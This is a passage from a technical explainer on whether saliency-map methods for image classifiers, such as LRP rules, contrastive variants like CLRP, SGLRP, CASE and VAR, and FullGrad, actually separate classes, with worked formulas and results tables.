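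To check that this was the reason, Sixt and colleagues removed the mixing from DeepLIFT, so that positive signals passed only through positive weights and negative signals only through negative weights. Multiplying two matrices of negative numbers gives positive numbers, so each chain behaved like a chain of non-negative matrices. The altered DeepLIFT converged about as fast as the positive rule. This is better evidence than a comparison between two unrelated methods, because only one part of the method changed.

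The class signal can still fade when negative numbers are allowed. PatternNet, which replaces a layer's weights with signal directions estimated from data, also converged. In nearly all of VGG-16's layers, one direction in the matrix of patterns was more than six times as strong as the next strongest. Repeated multiplication therefore strengthens that direction relative to the others, whatever the signs of the numbers.

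### Bringing back negative relevance

The αβ rule can adjust how much negative relevance the network passes back:

$$R_i=\sum_j\left(\alpha\frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_k z_{kj}^+}-\beta\frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_k z_{kj}^-}\right)R_j .$$

Here $z_{ij}^+$ and $z_{ij}^-$ are the positive and negative contributions. Relevance is conserved if $\alpha-\beta=1$, a condition given in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016). For the unit with contributions of 2, 1 and −2, setting $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$ gives relevances of 2/3, 1/3 and 0, the same as the positive rule. Setting $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$ gives 4/3, 2/3 and −1, and $\alpha=5$ and $\beta=4$ gives 10/3, 5/3 and −4.

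The network with two regions shows why larger values help. Suppose the positive contributions follow the earlier matrix, while the negative ones come equally from both regions. Each layer then multiplies the relevance by

$$\alpha\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.3\\0.3&0.7\end{pmatrix}-\beta\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The second matrix turns $(1,-1)$ into zero, so each layer multiplies the gap between the cat and dog maps by $0.4\alpha$.

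| Setting | Change in the gap per layer | Gap after five layers | Map for "cat" after five layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1, β = 0 | × 0.4 | 0.010 | (0.505, 0.495) |
| α = 2, β = 1 | × 0.8 | 0.33 | (0.66, 0.34) |
| α = 5, β = 4 | × 2 | 32 | (16.5, −15.5) |

With the last setting, the class signal grows, but so does every other difference between the regions. An accidental difference of 0.01 becomes 0.32 after five layers. The total relevance is still 1, but it is now the sum of two large numbers that nearly cancel.

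In Sixt and colleagues' experiments on trained networks, the common setting $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$ converged. With $\alpha=5$, $\beta=4$, convergence on the VGG-16 was weaker, but the maps were noisier. On the ResNet-50, even this setting converged considerably. They didn't quantify the noise, and they tested too few settings to rule out a better compromise. But on the VGG-16, adjusting a single rule was enough to produce the trade-off between noise and class separation, even though the maps covered every layer.

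Depth also affects which setting works. According to *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017), $\alpha=2$ worked well on CaffeNet, while $\alpha=1$ was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. This is consistent with each extra layer amplifying the noise further. Both settings are still used, for example on game-playing agents in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

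*Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (Gibaru and Nyiri, 2026) compared several propagation rules on a VGG-16. Some rules produced maps that depended more on the class than others did. The basic rule was the least stable. A perturbation with a standard deviation of 0.00001 changed its map by 1.5%, compared with 0.06% to 0.11% for the other rules.

### Does theory justify the positive rule?

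Supporters of LRP often cite deep Taylor decomposition as its theoretical foundation. The idea is to compare a layer's input $x$ with a nearby "root point" $\tilde x$ and explain the difference in output. As long as no ReLU switches between the two points,

$$f(x)-f(\tilde x)=\nabla f(x)\cdot(x-\tilde x),$$

so each input's relevance is its gradient multiplied by its distance from the root point. Deep Taylor decomposition repeats this at every layer, and different ways of choosing the root points lead to different rules.

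Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, found that the choice of root points can decide the result. If the root points stay fixed when the input changes slightly, the method reduces to something like the gradient multiplied by the image. If they vary with the input, the theory can justify any map. The usual shortcut for computing the rules also doesn't ensure that the root points lie where the equation holds, and in a small network a substantial number of them did not.

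Gibaru and Nyiri prove that the common LRP rules all solve the same optimisation problem. Each rule conserves relevance while matching, as closely as possible, the proportions in which activation flowed forward through the network. The rules differ only in how they count those forward contributions. This justifies the rules much more precisely than the Taylor argument does, but it doesn't require the map to depend on the class, so the positive rule can solve the problem exactly and still lose the class signal.

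They also propose a rule that splits each unit's relevance between its positive and negative contributions according to how active the unit is. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, a more recent convolutional network, it was the most faithful rule they tested. But because this rule adds the two shares, whereas the αβ rule subtracts one of them, its matrices are non-negative and Sixt and colleagues' theorem probably applies to it too.

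This affects how to read their results on 200 photographs of cats and dogs. With both this rule and the positive rule, a VGG-16 gave an animal's head about 2.5 times as much relevance per pixel as its body. That may only show that the network responds strongly to heads in general, not that it uses them to tell cats from dogs.

### Using different rules in different layers

The positive rule loses the class signal and the basic rule adds noise, so one solution is to use each in the layers where it does the least harm. The composite rules that Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested use the basic rule or the ε rule in the fully connected layers near the output, and the αβ rule in the convolutional layers. Some versions also use a flat rule in the first layer, which divides a unit's relevance equally among all its inputs.

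In a photograph of a tiger cat and a Bernese mountain dog, the composite maps separated the two animals. The maps from a single rule did not, even those from the basic rule, which depend on the class in principle but were apparently too noisy for the difference to be visible.

To measure this, Kohlbrenner and colleagues divided the share of positive relevance inside an object's bounding box by the box's share of the image, so a uniform map scores 1. Before relying on the boxes, they confirmed that hiding the object lowered its logit more than hiding the background did.

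| Rule | PASCAL VOC, CaffeNet | ImageNet, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Composite, α = 2, flat first layer | 2.716 | 1.902 |
| Composite, α = 1 | 2.664 | 1.704 |
| Basic rule in every layer | 2.128 | 1.347 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1.943 | 1.640 |
| Positive rule in every layer | 1.486 | 1.609 |

The composite rules scored best on both datasets. The positive rule did much worse than the basic rule on PASCAL VOC, where many photographs contain several classes, because it tended to mark every object. It did better than the basic rule on ImageNet, where the photographs have boxes for only one class and marking every object barely lowers the score. The networks also differed, and Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute the basic rule's poor result on ImageNet to the greater depth of VGG-16.

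Sixt and colleagues agree that composite maps respond to the class on a VGG-16, but argue that this is true only at a coarse scale. The relevance stays distinct in the fully connected layers and starts to converge as soon as the αβ rule takes over. At position $u$, the map for class $c$ is then approximately

$$R_u^c\approx\lambda_u^c\,p_u ,$$

where $p_u$ is a fixed pattern and only its strength $\lambda_u^c$ depends on the class. The map can make the cat brighter than the dog, but the stripes within a bright area look the same whichever class the user chose. Guided Grad-CAM has the same weakness.

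A ResNet-50 has only one fully connected layer, and its global average pooling sends the same signal to every position of the last grid. The composite rule can therefore do little to build up differences between positions before the convolutional layers start to erase them. Sixt and colleagues found that the rule did not prevent convergence across the whole image on ResNet-50, so a composite rule that works on a VGG-16 may fail on a ResNet.

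The flat rule can make a map even coarser. When Kohlbrenner and colleagues used it in every convolutional and pooling layer of VGG-16, the result closely resembled a class activation map. The relevance reached the pixels, but the flat rule ignores what the filters compute. Such a map formally covers all of these layers but explains no more about them than Grad-CAM does.

Other comparisons favour careful tuning. Rao and colleagues found that LRP could locate objects better than every other method they tested, but only with well-chosen rules and parameters, and that the results were sensitive to the architecture. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) compares four rules on synthetic graphs in which the relevant nodes are known. When these nodes formed a clear structure, the ε and γ rules placed about 93% to 98% of the relevance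 on them. The γ rule gives extra weight to positive contributions without discarding the negative ones. The positive rule and the αβ rule did worse. When the signal was very sparse, all four rules placed only 17% to 23% of the relevance on the right nodes.

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) compared composite rules with the ε and positive rules applied throughout a network that answers questions about rendered scenes. A later version of this work claimed that deep Taylor explanations don't have the problems that Sixt and colleagues reported. Sixt and Landgraf tried to reproduce it and took the attempt as a sign that explanations are hard to judge by experiment.

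Several groups have noticed the loss of class information and tried subtracting the relevance of other classes. According to Sixt and colleagues, this increases class sensitivity but does not stop the underlying convergence.

### The dispute over randomisation tests

Some of the evidence against LRP comes from Adebayo and colleagues' test, which randomises a network's weights. Sixt and colleagues randomised the fully connected layers and even some of the convolutional ones, but the positive rule's maps stayed almost the same. Binder and colleagues, who include several of LRP's original developers, argue that there may be good reasons for a correct map to stay similar. They give two, in addition to their objections about noise and about lower layers that remain intact.

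In ResNets, signals can bypass a block's weights. Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer near the end of a ResNet-34 and found that the logits were still strongly correlated with the original ones and the LRP map hardly changed. They then separated the relevance that had passed through the randomised weights from the relevance that had bypassed them. The first part changed a lot, but the second, which was larger, barely changed. Since the network's output was largely the same, a similar map was the correct result.

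Their other reason is that strong activations tend to dominate whatever the later weights are. Suppose two groups have the same number of units, and every activation in one group is at least five times as large as any in the other. If the later weights are random and the strong group's total contribution is positive, their formula gives the weak group only about a 6% chance of contributing more. Regions with strong activations should therefore stay prominent in the map after randomisation.

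This defence is reasonable for random weights, but it is less reassuring if the goal is to separate classes. It is close to Gur and colleagues' explanation of how a large, sharply lit dog can dominate the map for "cat". Trained class weights are not random, and they can favour the weak activations of a half-hidden cat. When they do, the map should reflect that.

The random-class comparison also avoids most of Binder and colleagues' objections, because it leaves the network intact and changes only the logit. Noise might explain a score of 0.4, but not one close to 1. The cosine measurements don't rely on structural similarity or randomised weights.

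Binder and colleagues accept that a map should change when the model does. They recommend using the randomisation test only to establish whether there is any effect, not to rank methods by its size. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) similarly calls the test necessary but not sufficient.

Hedström et al. tried to repair the test in *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023) and developed the work further in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). One version uses sampling to reduce the influence of noise. The other randomises the whole model and measures how much more complex the map becomes, instead of using similarity scores. They report that both are more reliable than the original. But the second version would be of limited use for checking class separation, because randomising every layer at once cannot show whether a map depends on the last layer, where the weights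 for "cat" and "dog" are.

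## Contrastive methods: subtracting the evidence for other classes

If the maps for "cat" and "dog" both highlight everything conspicuous in a photograph, subtracting one from the other should remove what they share. Contrastive methods are built on this idea:

$$\text{contrastive map}=\max(0,\;R^{\text{target}}-R^{\text{rival}}).$$

The maximum discards pixels that give more evidence for the rival class. The early versions start from relevance propagation with the positive rule, which produces maps that have little noise but barely depend on the class. These versions differ mainly in what they subtract.

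### What to subtract

Zhang and colleagues added a contrast step to excitation backpropagation in 2016. To explain "elephant", Zhang and colleagues invent a "non-elephant" unit by reversing the signs of the elephant unit's incoming weights. Let $\bar Z_n^+$ be the positive rule's top-layer matrix computed from these reversed weights. If the backward pass stops at layer $m$, the map is

$$\max\big(0,\;Z_m^+\cdots Z_{n-1}^+\,(Z_n^+-\bar Z_n^+)\,e_c\big).$$

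Suppose the elephant logit receives contributions of 2, 1 and −2 from three units. The elephant unit passes down shares of $(2/3, 1/3, 0)$ and the non-elephant unit passes down $(0, 0, 1)$, so the difference is $(2/3, 1/3, -1)$. This is the αβ rule with α = β = 1, but only in the top layer. The method therefore subtracts the evidence against "elephant", rather than the evidence for another animal. The rule is linear in the starting signal, so one backward pass is enough.

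Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, applied the idea to layer-wise relevance propagation and called the result CLRP. One version reverses the weights as above. The other uses all the remaining classes as the rival and divides the target's score equally among them. With $N$ classes and target $t$, the backward pass starts from

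$$v_t=S_t,\qquad v_k=-\frac{S_t}{N-1}\quad\text{for } k\neq t .$$

On ImageNet each rival receives 1/999 of the penalty, so if the target is a cat, the dog beside it counts no more than an absent airliner. Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, weight the rivals by the probabilities $p_k$ that the network gives them. Their method, SGLRP, starts from the gradient of the target's probability with respect to each logit:

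$$v_t=p_t(1-p_t),\qquad v_k=-p_t\,p_k\quad\text{for } k\neq t .$$

If the network gives the cat a probability of 0.6, the dog 0.3 and all other classes 0.1 in total, SGLRP's starting signals are 0.24 for the cat, −0.18 for the dog and −0.06 for the other classes combined. The dog class now accounts for three quarters of the penalty. SGLRP still does badly when the target fills the whole image or is only a minor part of it.

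### Why subtraction amplifies noise

When the maps for two classes are nearly equal, a small percentage error in either one can be as large as the difference between them. Suppose a pixel has a value of 100 in the cat map and 99 in the dog map, so the class signal is the difference of 1. A 1% error in the cat value doubles the difference if it raises the value to 101 and eliminates it if it lowers the value to 99.

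Errors that affect both maps equally do less damage. If both values are 10% too high, the difference is 1.1 instead of 1. But a pattern common to both maps can still shape the result. On a VGG-16, relevance maps are roughly the fixed pattern $p_u$ times the class-dependent strength $\lambda_u^c$, so subtracting two of them gives

$$R_u^{\text{cat}}-R_u^{\text{dog}}\approx(\lambda_u^{\text{cat}}-\lambda_u^{\text{dog}})\,p_u .$$

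If the fixed pattern is strongest at edges, the difference will also be strongest there. Subtraction can pick out the cat's edges instead of the dog's, but the result is still mostly a map of edges.

Subtraction also doesn't change the backward pass below the top layer, so the class signal fades as before. Rescaling makes a faint difference visible again, but it can't restore all the detail. For example, if one component of the difference shrinks to 60% of its size at each layer and another to 20%, after five layers they are at 0.078 and 0.0003 of their original sizes. Rescaling the first to full strength leaves the second at 0.4%. With enough layers, contrasts between quite different pairs of classes could all show the same slow-fading component.

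The order of operations also matters, because subtracting at the top and propagating the difference avoids a rounding problem. In the earlier network with two regions, the cat and dog maps differ by about 0.00000001 after 20 layers. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can't represent so small a difference between numbers near 0.5, so subtracting the finished maps would give zero.

Gu and colleagues argued that relevance maps don't depend on the class because the ReLUs and max-pooling layers determine which pixels can receive relevance, and their settings are the same for every class. This can't be the whole reason, because the ordinary gradient passes through the same layers, with the same settings, without converging. Sixt and colleagues also disagree with this explanation.

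### Better at pointing, worse at outlining

The clearest evidence for contrastive methods comes from the pointing game. Rebuffi and colleagues tested each method on PASCAL VOC at its best-performing layer.

| Method | ResNet-50, all images | ResNet-50, difficult images | VGG16, all images | VGG16, difficult images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excitation backpropagation | 84.5% | 71.5% | 77.5% | 57.8% |
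| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 90.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% | 67.0% |
| Grad-CAM | 90.3% | 82.3% | 86.6% | 74.0% |

The gains are large, especially when another class is present, but even with them the method only matches Grad-CAM on the ResNet-50 and performs worse on the VGG16. On the ResNet-50, the best maps for the difficult images came from the last of the network's four stages, so they cover little more of the network than Grad-CAM does.

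Zhang and colleagues also tried contrast on other methods. For the gradient, reversing the weights only reverses the signs, so the two maps of the gradient's size are identical and subtracting one from the other gives zero everywhere. For CAM, contrast doesn't move the highest point. For DeconvNet, it raised the score on the difficult PASCAL VOC images from 49.4% to 67.7%. This suggests that contrast mainly helps methods that discard negative evidence, by restoring some of it.

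Subtracting the evidence for other classes makes maps worse at showing a whole object. When Zhang and colleagues used their maps to draw boxes around the main objects in ImageNet photographs, contrast raised the error rate from 38.7% to 57.0%. They explain that a contrastive map usually highlights only an object's most distinctive part.

Gu and colleagues tested CLRP by covering a 9×9 patch at the map's highest point and measuring how far the true class's score fell. On a VGG16, the average fall was 0.371 for ordinary relevance propagation and 0.384 and 0.391 for the two versions of CLRP. Guided backpropagation produced the largest fall, 0.448, even though its maps hardly depend on the class. The test is therefore a poor measure of class separation.

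Iwana and colleagues improved the test by also explaining the second most probable class, which is often a less prominent object. Covering the patch chosen by ordinary relevance propagation made that class more probable, presumably because the patch lay on the main object. Covering SGLRP's patches lowered the probability most at every patch size, and CLRP's patches did better than Guided Grad-CAM's. The test may favor SGLRP, however, because SGLRP explains the same probability that the test measures. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) raises this objection to a 2022 method that also propagates from the probability instead of the logit, arguing that it seems obvious such a method will win on a test scored by probability.

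CLRP can also distinguish units inside the network. For a photograph of a toyshop, ordinary relevance propagation gave almost identical maps for eight units in a VGG16's first fully connected layer. CLRP linked three of them to a toy lion, a gorilla and a monkey. When Gu and colleagues covered the patch chosen for a unit, that unit's activation usually fell the most, which would be unlikely if the maps were random noise.

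The evidence on image quality is less favourable. Gur and colleagues found that CLRP and SGLRP separated two objects in a photograph, but described the maps as volatile and strongly inclined to highlight edges. They also compared the maps with outlines of the objects, using the share of correctly labelled pixels and mean average precision (mAP), which depends on how the map ranks the pixels.

| Method | ImageNet, pixel accuracy | ImageNet, mAP | PASCAL VOC, pixel accuracy | PASCAL VOC, mAP |
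|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation | 74.9% | 69.9% | 66.6% | 40.8% |
| CLRP | 53.3% | 54.6% | 72.8% | 37.9% |
| SGLRP | 54.5% | 55.1% | 73.1% | 32.6% |

On ImageNet, the contrastive maps did little better than chance. Gur and colleagues counted each map's positive pixels as the object, and a map with random signs would get half the pixels right. They thresholded the ordinary relevance maps at their mean value instead of at zero, so the comparison between the two kinds of map may be slightly unfair.

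PASCAL VOC photographs often contain several classes, which may explain the better accuracy there. But better accuracy doesn't prove that the outlines are better, since a blank map is 80% accurate when the object fills a fifth of the picture. Mean average precision fell on this dataset too.

Gur and colleagues' negative perturbation test supports the claim that contrast adds class information. Ordinary relevance propagation had an area under the curve of 26.8 whether the map explained the predicted class or the true class. When the map explained the true class instead of the predicted one, CLRP's score rose from 29.8 to 31.6 and SGLRP's from 29.9 to 32.4. Grad-CAM's score rose slightly less, from 37.8 to 39.4, but was much higher for both classes.

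### CASE: contrast for Grad-CAM

Class separation can also fail at the last convolutional layer, even though fading is not the problem there. In 2025, Williamson and colleagues checked for such failures using their overlap test for a network's two top-scoring classes. To pass, a method must have a median overlap significantly below half. Besides the methods already described, they tested Grad-CAM++, which weights the gradients differently, and Ablation-CAM, which weights each channel by how much the logit falls without it. The table shows the results on ImageNet.

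| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| Ablation-CAM | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| LayerCAM | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Grad-CAM++ | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Score-CAM | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| CASE | pass | pass | pass | pass |

Williamson and colleagues conclude that most methods fail to distinguish between competing classes. That is a little too sweeping, since the five older methods passed in 10 of 20 cases. A fairer conclusion is that none of them is reliable on every network. On a second dataset, CIFAR-100, the study reports results only for DenseNet, where every method passed in all five training runs.

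Even DenseNet's good results depend on the layer. Williamson and colleagues used the last convolution, where fewer than 20 channels are active per class, and suggest that these channels are highly selective. But in a standard DenseNet-201 this layer produces 32 of the 1,920 channels that reach the classifier, so the maps that passed there leave out most of the evidence for either class. At the normalisation layer just before the final pooling, where about 1,050 channels are active, only Score-CAM and CASE passed.

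CASE, their own method, corrects the gradient before multiplying it by the activations. Let $g_u$ be the gradient of the target logit at the chosen layer, and $\bar g$ the average gradient for the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target. CASE removes the part of $g_u$ that lies along $\bar g$:

$$g_u^{\perp}=g_u-\frac{g_u\cdot\bar g}{\|\bar g\|^2}\,\bar g .$$

If the cat's gradient is $(3,1)$ and the rivals' average is $(1,1)$, the shared part is $(2,2)$ and CASE keeps $(1,-1)$.

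The formula may be flawed because it removes the rivals' direction even when the two gradients point in opposing directions. Suppose the cat's gradient is $(1,1)$ and the rivals' is $(-1,0)$. The first feature raises the cat logit and lowers the others, so it is the best evidence for telling the cat from its rivals. CASE deletes it and keeps $(0,1)$, whereas plain subtraction would strengthen it and give $(2,1)$. Opposed gradients may be rare, because classes that a network confuses probably have similar gradients. Williamson and colleagues checked 4,774 maps and found none in which the correction removed nearly everything, but they don't report how often the gradients were opposed.

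CASE has an advantage in the overlap test because the second-ranked class is likely to be one of the three whose gradients it removes. A more independent test is to hide the most salient 5% of pixels and measure how much the network's confidence falls. On ConvNeXt, CASE lowered confidence by 0.205, significantly more than LayerCAM (0.169) and Ablation-CAM (0.170). The differences on DenseNet and ResNet were not significant. On VGG, LayerCAM (0.154) and Score-CAM (0.147) lowered confidence more than CASE (0.132).

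A loss like the one on VGG is to be expected. Fur may not separate a cat from a dog, but it helps distinguish both from hundreds of other classes, so hiding it can lower the network's confidence a lot. Varying the number of rival classes from one to ten made little difference to the results of either test. Williamson and colleagues did not compare CASE with CLRP or any other contrastive method.

### VAR: comparing classes pixel by pixel

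Walter, Vreeken and Fischer (2025), in *Now you see me! A framework for obtaining class-relevant saliency maps*, object that subtraction loses features shared by related classes, even if the network relied on them. Their framework, VAR, makes the classes compete for each pixel instead. It takes the ordinary maps $H_k$ for a chosen set of classes $K$ and gives class $c$ the weight

$$M_c(i,j)=\frac{e^{H_c(i,j)/0.1}}{\sum_{k\in K}e^{H_k(i,j)/0.1}} .$$

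VAR multiplies the pixel's value by the weight if the weight exceeds an equal share, $1/|K|$, by more than 0.01. Otherwise it sets the pixel to zero.

Suppose a patch of fur has a value of 0.8 for "cat", 0.8 for "lynx" and 0.1 for "truck". The cat and the lynx each get a weight of about 0.5, well above an equal share of one third, so the fur stays in both maps. Subtracting the lynx map from the cat map would remove it. But if the set contains only the cat and the lynx, neither exceeds an equal share and the fur disappears from both maps. Shared features therefore remain only if the set includes a class that lacks them. One of the selection rules Walter and colleagues propose combines the most probable classes with the least probable one.

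VAR is also sensitive to small differences. If two classes have values of 0.800 and 0.795 at a pixel, VAR gives the first class a weight of 0.512 and keeps the pixel in its map, but removes the pixel entirely from the second class's map. An error of less than 1% in either value could reverse this result.

To test VAR, Walter and colleagues arranged four ImageNet photographs in a 2×2 grid and measured what share of each map fell in the correct quarter. A map spread evenly over the grid would score 0.25.

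| Method | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 with VAR | Vision transformer | Vision transformer with VAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.35 | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

The guided backpropagation result matters most for the trade-off between coverage and class separation. The method's maps cover every layer and look almost the same for every class, yet comparing four of them puts 89% of the salience in the right place. Some class information must therefore reach the pixels as small differences between the maps.

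These conditions were favourable, though, because Walter and colleagues gave VAR the four correct classes and each object had a quarter of the image to itself. On ordinary COCO photographs, VAR raised the share of guided backpropagation's map that fell on the right object only from 0.15 to 0.22. The average gain across five methods on the ResNet-50 was 0.04.

In one example, a ResNet-50 classified a photograph of a zebra and a bison as a zebra with a probability of 1.00. Covering the pixels that guided backpropagation marked for "bison" reduced this probability to 0.00, so the map had evidently marked the zebra too. VAR separated the two animals better, since covering the pixels it marked for "bison" left the zebra probability at 0.97, while covering those it marked for "zebra" reduced it to 0.01.

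On tests that restore the most salient pixels of a blurred image first, VAR raised scores on the ResNet-50 by only 0.01 or 0.02 and often lowered them on the vision transformer. Guided Grad-CAM's score, for instance, fell from 0.62 to 0.54 in the version of the test that measures accuracy. Walter and colleagues attribute such losses to VAR's focus on distinguishing features, such as the handle of a mug instead of the whole mug. VAR's maps also changed more than the original maps when the researchers randomised the network's weights. This may be partly because VAR amplifies small differences, which would make any map less stable.

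### How the rival changes the question

*Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) distinguishes the question "Why P?" from "Why P, rather than Q?" The answer to the second depends heavily on Q. Suppose three features of a photograph contribute to the logits as follows.

| Feature | Cat | Dog | Truck | Cat minus dog | Cat minus truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
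| Slit pupils | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Collar | 1 | 3 | 0 | −2 | 1 |

A contrastive saliency map for a cat depends on the class it is compared with. The main evidence for the cat is its fur when the other class is a truck, but its pupils when the other class is a dog. In the comparison with a dog, the collar is also evidence against the cat. Both maps could be correct, and neither improves on the other.

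CLRP penalizes all other classes equally, so it compares the target with an average class, which for most targets is closer to the truck than to the dog. It should therefore leave in features that similar classes share, and Gu and colleagues acknowledge that its maps for similar classes remain similar. SGLRP and CASE concentrate on close competitors, so they are better suited to showing why a network chose one breed of dog over another.

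Subtracting the evidence for a close rival class can also remove evidence that the network used for the target class. In one of Iwana and colleagues' examples, SGLRP removes almost all of the spider from the map for "spider web". That makes sense if the user wants to know what favours "spider web" over "spider". But if the network recognises webs partly by the spiders in them, the map omits some of the evidence behind the prediction.

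DiffCAM, another method from 2025, highlights the features that set an example apart from a group of reference examples instead of a rival class. With healthy scans as the reference, the map would show what is unusual about a patient's scan, which may not be what led a classifier to its diagnosis.

The choice of rival class matters most when people use saliency maps to look for mistakes in what a model has learned. Suppose a chest X-ray classifier has learned that a certain hospital's label in the corner of the image makes both pneumonia and tuberculosis more likely. If the label raises both logits equally, a map of pneumonia minus tuberculosis will not show it. An ordinary map for pneumonia could reveal the label, as could a contrast with "healthy".

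## Combining maps from all layers: FullGrad, weighted averages and attribution guided factorization

Grad-CAM keeps the class signal by stopping at the last convolutional layer, which makes its maps coarse. Maps from earlier layers are finer but usually separate classes less well. Several methods combine maps from many layers to try to get both benefits. The combined map often looks sharp and highlights the correct object, but the sharp detail and the class information may come from different layers.

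### FullGrad

Multiplying each pixel by its gradient and adding up the results gives the logit only in a network without biases, the constants that units add to their inputs before the ReLU. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, show that including the biases makes the sum exact for any ReLU network:

$$S_c(x)=\nabla_xS_c\cdot x+\nabla_bS_c\cdot b,$$

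where $b$ lists all the biases. Suppose a network computes $S=2\max(0,3x-1)+0.5$ and the input is $x=1$, so the logit is 4.5. The input has a gradient of 6 and contributes 6. The hidden unit's bias of −1 has a gradient of 2 and contributes −2, and the final bias contributes 0.5.

Srinivas and Fleuret wanted an explanation that accounts for the whole logit and stays the same as long as no ReLU switches. They prove that no saliency map can do both in general. As long as no ReLU switches, a network with $D$ input pixels is a linear function with $D$ weights and a constant, but a saliency map contains only $D$ numbers. They solve this by scoring the biases as well as the pixels.

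These scores are exact, but they aren't always informative. In the earlier example of a logit that stops rising once a pixel's brightness passes 1, the full gradient at a brightness of 2 attributes the whole logit to a bias, so the user learns nothing about the pixel.

In a convolutional layer, each filter adds its bias at every cell, so the bias scores form a grid that software can draw over the photograph. FullGrad adds up these grids for all channels $k$ of all convolutional layers $l$:

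$$\text{FullGrad}_c=\psi(\nabla_xS_c\odot x)+\sum_l\sum_k\psi\big(b^{k,l}\,G^{k,l}\big).$$

Here $G^{k,l}$ is the gradient of the logit with respect to the channel's values before the ReLU. The function $\psi$ takes absolute values, rescales them to between 0 and 1, and enlarges the grid to the image's size. After these steps the terms no longer add up to the logit, and Srinivas and Fleuret call the map approximate.

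### How the class disappears from FullGrad

In a network with global average pooling, the gradient at each active cell of a channel in the last convolutional layer is the class weight divided by the number of cells in the channel. Suppose a channel has four cells, three of them active, a bias of 0.5, and a weight of 4 for the cat and −0.8 for the dog. Multiplying the bias by the gradient gives each active cell a score of 0.5 for the cat and −0.1 for the dog. Taking absolute values removes the sign, and rescaling removes the difference in size, so both maps have a 1 in the three active cells and a 0 in the fourth.

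The same happens for any class with a nonzero weight, so the layer that best separates classes does not help separate them in the combined map. In earlier layers the gradient varies from cell to cell, so some of the difference between classes can remain. Rescaling each layer as a whole, instead of each channel, would preserve the relative sizes of the weights but not their signs.

One of the paper's peer reviewers raised this worry and asked for evidence that the finished maps still depend on the class (NeurIPS, 2019). The reviewer pointed to guided backpropagation as a method whose attractive pictures had misled people. Srinivas and Fleuret responded with an experiment that altered handwritten digits to resemble other digits. The results were good, but the experiment used a different $\psi$, so it doesn't show that the standard FullGrad map is class-specific.

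Keeping the signs doesn't fully solve the problem either. The reviewer's example was $y=10-\max(0,b-x)$. If $b=3$ and $x=1$, then $y=8$. The input contributes 1 to this output, and the bias $b$ contributes −3. A map that adds both scores at the input's position shows −2 there, even though raising $x$ raises $y$.

The same reviewer noticed that FullGrad leaves each bias score at its own cell instead of spreading it over the cell's receptive field, which limits what the map covers. The input term passes through every layer, but a bias score from the tenth layer does not reflect how the first nine layers produced the features there. The map also omits the biases of fully connected layers because they have no position in the image.

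When Gur and colleagues gave a VGG-19 photographs containing two clearly visible objects, FullGrad produced similar maps for both classes. This result fits the calculation above, although they compared the maps by eye.

### Whether the biases help

FullGrad's exact decomposition is one of many. In the small network above, the hidden unit's activation and gradient are both 2, so the logit can also be written as $2\times2+0.5$. Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, points out that the decomposition can start at any layer, by adding that layer's activations times their gradients to the bias scores of the layers above.

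To compare the two kinds of score, she removed pixels from least to most salient until the network changed its prediction, and recorded how much of the image she had removed. To correct for the general effect of removing pixels, she then subtracted the result for a map that the same method had produced for a different image. Activation scores beat bias scores in every layer of a VGG-16. Adding up activation maps from only the top three layers beat a version of FullGrad that used all layers, and adding further layers helped a little more.

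Grabska-Barwińska also retrained a ResNet-50 while gradually reducing its biases to zero. The network kept more than 99% of its performance, and its input scores alone added up to the logit, but the best maps she could get from it were no better than before. She concluded that FullGrad's success comes from combining layers, not from the exact sum.

In the original ResNet-50, combining maps helped much less. The average of the top two layers gave the best maps, and adding more layers made them slightly worse. Her maps also use absolute values, and she tested only the class that the network chose, so her results show which scores find important pixels but not which ones separate classes.

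### Weighted averages

FullGrad gives no layer an explicit weight. But it counts every channel equally, and later layers usually have more channels, so the coarse layers count for more in practice. Rebuffi and colleagues tried four schemes for setting the weights explicitly. One weights each layer by how much its average activations vary across images of different classes. Another uses the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the layer's features. The third makes the weight proportional to depth, and the fourth gives every layer the same weight.

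The variation in activations, like the classification accuracy, generally rose with depth, which again suggests that later layers contain more class information. In VGG16, however, the variation fell in the last two layers even as accuracy rose.

With weights $\gamma_l$ that add up to 1, the maps $m_l$ can form a sum or a product:

$$\sum_l\gamma_l\,m_l\qquad\text{or}\qquad\prod_l m_l^{\gamma_l}.$$

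Suppose a late layer's cat map is 0.9 on the cat and 0.1 on the dog, while an early layer's is 0.6 on the cat and 0.9 on the dog. If each layer has a weight of 0.5, the weighted sum is 0.75 on the cat and 0.5 on the dog, and the weighted product is about 0.73 on the cat and 0.3 on the dog. The product suppresses the dog more because a low value in either map is enough to make the result low.

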